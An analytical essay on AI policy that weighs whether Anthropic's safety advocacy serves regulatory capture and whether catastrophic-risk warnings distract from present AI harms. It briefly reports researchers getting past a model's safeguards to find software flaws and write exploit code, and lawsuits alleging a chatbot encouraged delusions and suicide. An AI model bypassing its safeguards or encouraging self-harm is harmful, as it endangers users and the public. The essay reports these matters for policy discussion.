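The exemption in SB 53 looks like good evidence that Anthropic does not want to crush small competitors, but Stigler's theory offers another explanation. He noticed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Startups' political strength may explain the exemption as much as Anthropic's generosity does. The exemption also protected Anthropic's reputation. KQED reported that Amodei was anxious to avoid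 both hurting competitors and being accused of it.

The behaviour of the other companies is more informative. If safety rules reliably helped large AI companies shut out small ones, the large companies should have welcomed them. Instead, the AI Now Institute recalls that large parts of the tech industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", and Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, the heavier bill, because he thought its precise tests would soon be out of date. If Anthropic had wanted to burden its rivals with regulation, he might have supported that bill more strongly.

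Anthropic gave up very little by supporting SB 53. Wiener's office says the law codifies what the leading developers had already promised to do voluntarily. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or an attempt at regulatory capture.

### The case for open models

The capture charge is more persuasive when it concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run or alter them. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. ASL-3, by contrast, depends on classifiers that monitor conversations and security controls that keep the weights from getting out. If lawmakers required such protections for every model above some level of ability, publishing their weights would become illegal, whether or not anyone intended to ban it.

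Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this accusation in a reply to Murphy in November 2025. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He claimed they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

Investors had raised similar objections to SB 1047. Anjney Midha, speaking for a16z, said computing power was growing so quickly that the bill's threshold would soon cover much more than the tech giants' best models, and that it "would really hurt startups and burden small developers". Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents also feared legal liability would lead companies like Meta to stop publishing their models, leaving startups that could not afford to train their own with nothing to build on.

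These critics have commercial interests too. LeCun's employer, Meta, had built much of its AI strategy on open models, although he was reportedly about to leave. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would have to follow the rules or pay more for closed models. Anthropic's defenders also have interests. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys" in October 2025. Meta's interests do not refute LeCun's charge any more than Anthropic's interests refute its warnings.

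SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their unreleased weights but leaves them free to release others, so it does not do what LeCun feared. His argument is about how the law might change in the future, and he has a point about that.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and address their specific risks. He also thought that open models only partly distribute power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing power. Sacks replied that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks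 it is "too powerful to centralize".

This argument is better than the one Sacks made in 2025, but it undercuts that earlier argument. If AI is too powerful to centralise, warnings about its power are not just fear-mongering. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is more dangerous for a few companies to control the strongest models or for everyone to have them. That depends largely on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. If one person with a published model could start a pandemic, it would help little that a million others had the same model. If defenders gain at least as much as attackers do, concentrated power is the bigger worry.

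### The order that took Fable offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block every foreign national from using the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

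The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. Fable also wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every model it tried could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then it had added a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

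The company had spent the spring explaining how dangerous its models could be, and now it had to argue that these particular findings were routine. It lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest models while its competitors kept selling theirs. This is roughly the opposite of regulatory capture, and it shows that being thought dangerous can cost a company money.

That still does not settle why Anthropic issued its warnings, because people sometimes gamble for profit and lose. The answer depends on what Anthropic expected when it gave the warnings, and it probably did not expect an export ban on a product it had just launched.

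Anthropic still supported regulation after the order. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A careful company would want such a scale, but Stigler's work on regulatory capture gives readers good reason to pay attention when the largest firms in an industry help write a standard by which officials may later judge everyone.

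### The opposite theory

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, suspects AI companies of using frightening talk to ward off outside regulation, rather than to bring it about as Sacks alleges. She thinks such talk makes the companies look like the only people who could keep the technology under control.

Both could be right about different companies. The industry's resistance to SB 1047 fits Vallor's account well, since several companies that opposed it had publicly acknowledged serious risks. Anthropic's support for SB 53, and for a legal power to block its own releases, fits it less well. But if a critic counts support for regulation as evidence of capture and opposition as evidence of evasion, no company could prove the theory wrong. To avoid this, the critic has to say beforehand which rules a sincere company would support.

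### Slowing down, and on whose terms

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow the development of frontier AI. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier lab, a common set of rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing labs, responded favourably.

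Sacks answered that nothing was stopping Anthropic and OpenAI from slowing down, but he objected to what they wanted from the government. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop seeking an approval process that would override product liability. He preferred to let lawsuits and the market discipline them.

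He is right that a safety pause can look a lot like a cartel, since in both cases competitors agree to hold back. But he doesn't address why they want an agreement. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and agreeing with rivals to slow down may break antitrust law. Liability is also limited, because it works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

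The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) also attacked the plan, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes that Amodei is sincere but "is not worried enough to delay going public", and thinks the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them. He argues that if AI companies pay the evaluators well, the evaluators will depend on them, and if the companies pay badly, the evaluators will soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Sacks and Karpf both think the plan serves Anthropic, but Sacks concludes that the government should stay out, while Karpf concludes that it should take charge.

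If Congress required outside evaluation, the law would probably cost companies much more than SB 53 does, so the worry about smaller competitors would be more justified. How much more would depend on how the law defined a frontier lab and whether the companies got to write that definition.

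## The charge that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

SB 53 and Amodei's plan for a slowdown both address catastrophic risks. Some AI ethics scholars object to this focus, arguing that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom automated systems already harm, and that this suits the companies selling those systems.

### The harms these scholars mean

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna open their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, with a Senate forum on AI where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Bender and Hanna call such language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios".

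These critics would rather discuss present harms, such as the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020. Police arrested him in front of his young daughters after a facial recognition system matched his driver's licence photo to a video of a theft by someone else. After a similar mistake in 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours, and she began having contractions in custody. The book also describes apps that make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and a system that the Israeli military used to widen its choice of targets in Gaza.

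In Scientific American, the same two scholars add discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (Bender, 2023), given to Congress, lists more harms, including the exploited workers and "data theft" behind the models, the models' carbon footprint and water use, and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure gig work.

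Several of these harms have little to do with chatbots. Anthropic does not sell facial recognition to the police, so it could not have prevented Williams's arrest. Bender and Hanna would answer that this is why "AI" is a bad term, because it lumps unrelated products together, and lawmakers discussing "AI risk" may never get to the facial recognition that police are using.

The charge became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business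 reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blamed the harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", according to DAIR's summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

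Their target then was a non-profit campaigning for the companies to stop. By April 2026 Bender was making the same complaint to the BBC about the companies' own warnings. "They're saying 'look over here,' never mind the environmental destruction," she said. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab repeated her remarks in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

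### What has to be true

The charge has four premises: attention and political effort are limited, warnings about catastrophic risk take a share of them, less is done about present harms as a result, and AI companies benefit from this.

Nobody disputes the first. But it doesn't follow that a warning about bioweapons takes time from discrimination, because it could just as well take time from tax policy. A falling share can also hide a rising total. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings on AI in a year, four of them on catastrophe. Alarming news then leads it to hold 30, with 12 on catastrophe. Present harms have dropped from 80% of the hearings to 60%, but they now get 18 hearings instead of 16. (The figures are invented.)

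Even a real loss of attention to present harms might be justified if the catastrophe were likely enough. Bender and Hanna avoid this problem by treating the danger as imaginary, which makes any time spent on it a waste. Recent events have weakened that part of their case. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 podcast episode, Bender and Hanna (2026) played a clip of a researcher claiming that the leading AI companies use AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called the claim "bullshit". In October, Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Hacking by AI agents has also been a present harm since the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction, though none of this shows that AI will wipe anyone out.

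Gary Marcus's version of the charge avoids this problem. He thinks many AI risks are real, but complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

Testing the charge requires specifying what is being displaced, which could be public concern, lawmakers' work or a company's own spending on safety. Good evidence about one may not help in assessing the others.

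### Public concern

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.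 In the third, they rated all three.

Readers of the frightening headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, readers also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants overall considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

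One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, cutoff 0.05). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from that study's published figures puts the 95% confidence interval between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

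However, these ratings do not fully test the charge, because a participant can give every harm a ten, whereas a person with one free evening or one vote has to choose among them. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to today's.

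The experiments cannot settle what happens in a parliament or a company, where a few people decide how to use a fixed number of hours or dollars. A minister may care as much about discrimination as before and still send the department's only two machine-learning experts to a summit on bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument plausibly explains how displacement could happen but does not measure how much has happened.

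### Lawmaking

Catastrophic risk has gained a place in politics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the UK's 2023 summit, California's SB 1047 and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. For comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR a two-year grant of $1.1 million. But most of the Future of Life Institute's money was a gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have given it to DAIR.

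At the UK summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, so it looks as if present harms were pushed aside. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that need international agreement, and that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems like bias. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its protections against both bias and bioweapons.

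Bender and Hanna's best example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of organised labour. In spring 2026 he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, and Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centres and jobs only in asides. When Sanders complained that the Senate was not seriously discussing the threat, Bender pointed out that the Senate had devoted one of Schumer's nine AI forums entirely to it, though the other eight were left for other topics.

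Sanders had not abandoned labour issues, though. Nathalie Maréchal, the podcast's guest, had recently attended his press conference with union leaders and found it "really on point". His committee had also published a report on AI and jobs in October 2025. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, written for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, supported the report's calls for a 32-hour week and a "robot tax", but criticised it for relying on ChatGPT's predictions instead of talking to workers. So Sanders may have started worrying about extinction without worrying less about jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is the usual pattern.

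Sanders's case also fits poorly with the premise that companies gain from attention to catastrophic risk. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the US had a strict safety regime. An AI company trying to distract Sanders from labour law probably would not have wanted this result. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, uses the bill to argue that the left should take the danger seriously.

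Governments have meanwhile acted on present harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which Bender and Hanna warned about in their first chapter, began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission.

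The EU amendment that created this ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and policing, where many of the harms on Bender's list occur, and they will now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The delay is a serious loss for the people she wants to protect, but the amendment was part of an effort to simplify rules for business, so worry about extinction is not the obvious cause. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that Africa's AI policies concentrate on economic development, and that their safety content is overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. In both places, attention to present harms seems to compete more with the pursuit of economic growth than with concern about catastrophe.

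*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown. This conclusion is slightly premature, because ChatGPT went from nothing to hundreds of millions of users in the same period, and lawsuits and new laws would probably have multiplied anyway. Without the warnings, there might have been twenty suits against OpenAI instead of nine, or fewer than nine if the warnings made prosecutors more suspicious of AI companies. A better test would compare similar legislatures that heard different amounts about catastrophic risk, or track what the same committee staff worked on before and after a prominent warning.

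### ASL-3 as a test case

Anthropic deliberately kept the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 narrow, writing that its ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". A critic could read this as an admission that the whole upgrade was meant to prevent a weapon that nobody is known to have made with the company's model, and did nothing about the harms on Bender's list.

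But a narrow safeguard does not show neglect, any more than a fire door shows that a landlord ignores damp. The system card for Opus 4 also reports tests for child safety and discriminatory bias, which Anthropic handles outside ASL-3. And a classifier that reads conversations could do nothing about low pay for data workers or the electricity a data centre uses. (It adds slightly to the electricity.)

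The charge would have real support if Anthropic had let its work on bias or child safety stagnate while the company grew, or had moved staff from that work to build ASL-3. If the budgets for ASL-3 and for present harms both grew, the narrow scope of ASL-3 would look like an ordinary division of tasks. To check this, outsiders would need several years of spending and headcount figures, broken down by type of harm, which Anthropic has not published.

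Anthropic's scaling policy already treats catastrophic and present harms differently, with a threshold for weapons but none for discrimination or encouraging self-harm. Testing for bias may well lead to improvements, but the company has published no rule for how bad a result must be before it restricts the model. Anthropic could argue that a pandemic is irreversible and a biased answer usually isn't. That would not convince the parents of a child who died after talking to a chatbot, because death is irreversible too.

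*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" came to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes. Funders would automatically give work on present harms lower priority, and governments would leave experts on those harms out of discussions about safety. In a coalition letter published by Free Press, people who describe facing discrimination and surveillance by AI systems complain that consultations about risk already treat their concerns as negligible because they are about "real and present danger and not science fiction".

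### Working on both

The companies reply that they work on both kinds of harm. OpenAI answered the attorneys general by pointing to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and offering to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Anthropic can point to its bias tests and to Jack Clark's 2025 request that the public make AI companies publish more about jobs and children's safety.

Gebru objects to AI companies overseeing themselves. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that Amodei, Altman and Musk market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that courts cannot hold them "liable through existing laws". More voluntary tests would do little to satisfy her. Her position on liability is surprisingly close to that of David Sacks, who also wants lawsuits to discipline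 the companies. Her description fits Anthropic less well than some of its competitors, since Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block its releases.

Bender has another answer that doesn't depend on attention being scarce. She told Congress that talk of malevolent machines is a "deflection" as well as a distraction, because it attributes potential harm to the technology instead of to people's choices. A company could double its spending on present harms and still deflect in this way. The objection is strong against Clark's description of AI as a "real and mysterious creature", but weaker against the ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop human criminals and which Anthropic's staff have to maintain.

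In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender was still asking regulators to attend to harms to workers, the environment, education and health care, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She had set out her demands in testimony three years earlier. Companies would have to document their training data and disclose when a system is automated, a person or organisation would always be accountable for its output, and people it harmed could seek redress. The companies could back up their reply by meeting these demands, because most would cost money and none would make a model sound more powerful.
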